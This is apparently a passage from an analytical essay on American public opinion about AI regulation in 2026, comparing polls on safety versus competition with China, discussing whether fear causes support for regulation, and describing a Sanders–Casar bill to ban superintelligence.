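Most people see falling behind China as a drawback. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% put a lead over other countries first. A Politico poll days earlier found much less agreement, with 48% supporting a pause and 31% supporting carrying on. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind".

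Reuters/Ipsos asked people to rank safety against beating China, but a person can want both. Someone who thinks safety matters more may also expect the United States to manage both, so they could choose safety in that poll and still tell Politico that falling behind would be unacceptable. The word "responsibly" also makes the safe option easy to choose, because few people favour irresponsible development.

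Part of the gap arises because fewer of Politico's respondents took a side. About 21% chose neither a pause nor carrying on, while 4% chose neither option in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Among those who did choose, 61% favoured a pause in Politico's poll and 76% favoured safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15.

Support depends on the policy proposed as well as its downside. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of registered voters chose stricter rules even if that meant potentially losing America's lead. The downside was nearly the same as in Politico's question, but rules leave companies free to keep building and a pause doesn't, so people may accept the risk of falling behind for rules but not for a pause. In December 2025, Fox News found that about 8 in 10 voters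 preferred a careful approach, an even milder demand than stricter rules, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China.

How much people dislike falling behind depends on where they think the race stands. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. Someone who believes the United States has already lost the lead may see little to lose from a pause, or may be desperate to catch up. In the same survey, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. In an earlier Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI, but 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans also favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security,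 which suggests that a large part of the public wants both.

People's stated views on China don't always predict their behavior. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores in early 2025, and that a third of adults report using TikTok. Worry about China may therefore influence how people judge a proposal more than which product they choose.

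Competition with other countries also divides the parties. The AI Policy Institute found Democrats and Republicans within six points of each other on standards, off switches and loss of control, but 11 points apart on limiting AI exports to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Labow found a similar split in September, when both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control but disagreed more about competition abroad. A politician who wants to break up the majority that supports a slowdown would do better to talk about China than to deny that AI is dangerous.

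International agreement is the obvious way to escape this choice, since the United States would not lose ground in the race if China slowed down too. But only 55% of respondents in the institute's June survey supported coordinating with allies on standards, while 26% opposed it. That is well below support for domestic rules, and a treaty with a rival would presumably be less popular than an arrangement with allies.

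### Perceived risk and support for regulation

The usual case for alarming people assumes that a warning makes the danger seem greater, and that people who see a greater danger then want stricter policies. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that seeing more danger and wanting stricter policies go together. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both mild measures, such as slowing development, and strong ones, such as bans. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies and their products were less supportive of restrictions.

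A correlation between fear of AI and support for regulation doesn't establish that raising someone's fear will raise their support. Suppose that half of an invented group of 100 people distrust big companies. Among the distrustful, 80% think AI is dangerous and 80% want strict rules. Among the rest, both figures are 20%. Within each half, the two opinions are unrelated. Of the 50 people who think AI is dangerous, 40 are distrustful, 32 of whom want strict rules, as do 2 of the other 10. Support for strict rules is therefore 68% among people who think AI is dangerous and 32% among those who don't, although the difference comes entirely from distrust of big companies.

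Suppose distrust of companies leads people both to fear AI and to support regulating it. A researcher who surveyed 100 people might find support for regulation 36 points higher among those who fear AI, and might conclude that fear drives support. But an essay that frightened all 100 would not win any new supporters. Bullock and colleagues partly controlled for distrust, but some other trait could also produce both opinions.

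Support for a policy can also lead people to say that AI is dangerous. A warehouse worker who wants strict rules because she expects a robot to take her job may tell a pollster that AI is very dangerous, partly because it would feel odd to demand strict rules for something harmless.

The AI Policy Institute's figures on age show how hard it is to tell whether concern produces support for a policy. Concern about AI was 41% among voters under 35 and 73% among those 65 and over, and 50% of young voters supported mandatory government review of powerful models, compared with 65% of all voters. Concern could explain the difference in support, but so could age differences in trust in federal agencies or in daily use of chatbots. The age pattern also differs between surveys. Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's September survey, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or over.

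Only a randomised trial can settle whether fear causes support for a policy. In the Oxford dissertation, the frightening article raised support for a pause more than the other articles did, but it did not outperform them on support for a federal agency. If that holds more widely, alarm should raise support most for the harsher measures, which also have the most room to gain it.

Trends over time are weaker evidence. In Quinnipiac's polls, the expectation of harm from AI rose about twice as much as demand for regulation between April 2025 and March 2026. This would fit with worry raising demand for regulation that was already close to its ceiling, but it would fit equally well with a third cause, such as dislike of AI companies, raising both.

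### Votes, priorities and phone calls

Legislators have little reason to act on public support that doesn't change anyone's vote. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when they were asked which of 13 issues they cared about. The low ranking is more believable because the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation and would surely have preferred a higher one. It also agrees with Jain's report that 6% of voters in early summer put AI among their top two issues.

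Bores had already tested the issue in a run for Congress. The AI industry made him one of its main targets, and he lost. His defeat doesn't show that voters were indifferent to AI, because the industry's opposition and other factors in the race could have reduced his vote.

Polls taken before the midterms on 3 November suggest that AI would have decided few people's votes. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. On 23 September, less than six weeks before the vote, Bernie Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now".

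Some Republicans may be open to persuasion on AI policy. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. In the same survey, 73% of Republicans prioritised safety in AI and 18% innovation, so a large group of Trump's supporters disagreed with his emphasis on innovation. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in early October, said Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

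Letters and calls to Congress would be better evidence than polls, because they take effort and legislators notice them. Crossen and colleagues examined them after *The Day After*, but nobody appears to have done so for September 2026.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September, fifteen days after the thread, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is vague, because software already exceeds people at many mental tasks and falls short at others.

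In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) introduced the bill with the line "You hit the brakes." The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

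The bill was already under way when Coxon resigned, but his thread may have made people more receptive to it. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Both did what Coxon had urged industry researchers to do, though nobody has shown that he was the reason. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented the bill as progressives "drawing a line in the sand" while others in industry and government were calling for a pause.

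In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 voters over two days in June, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and 21% preferred a ban to mandatory standards. Supporters of the bill could cite the first figure and opponents the second, but neither question described the bill itself, which bans superintelligence with no end date and has penalties that include prison.

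Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. In the June survey, 77% of Republican voters had preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation.
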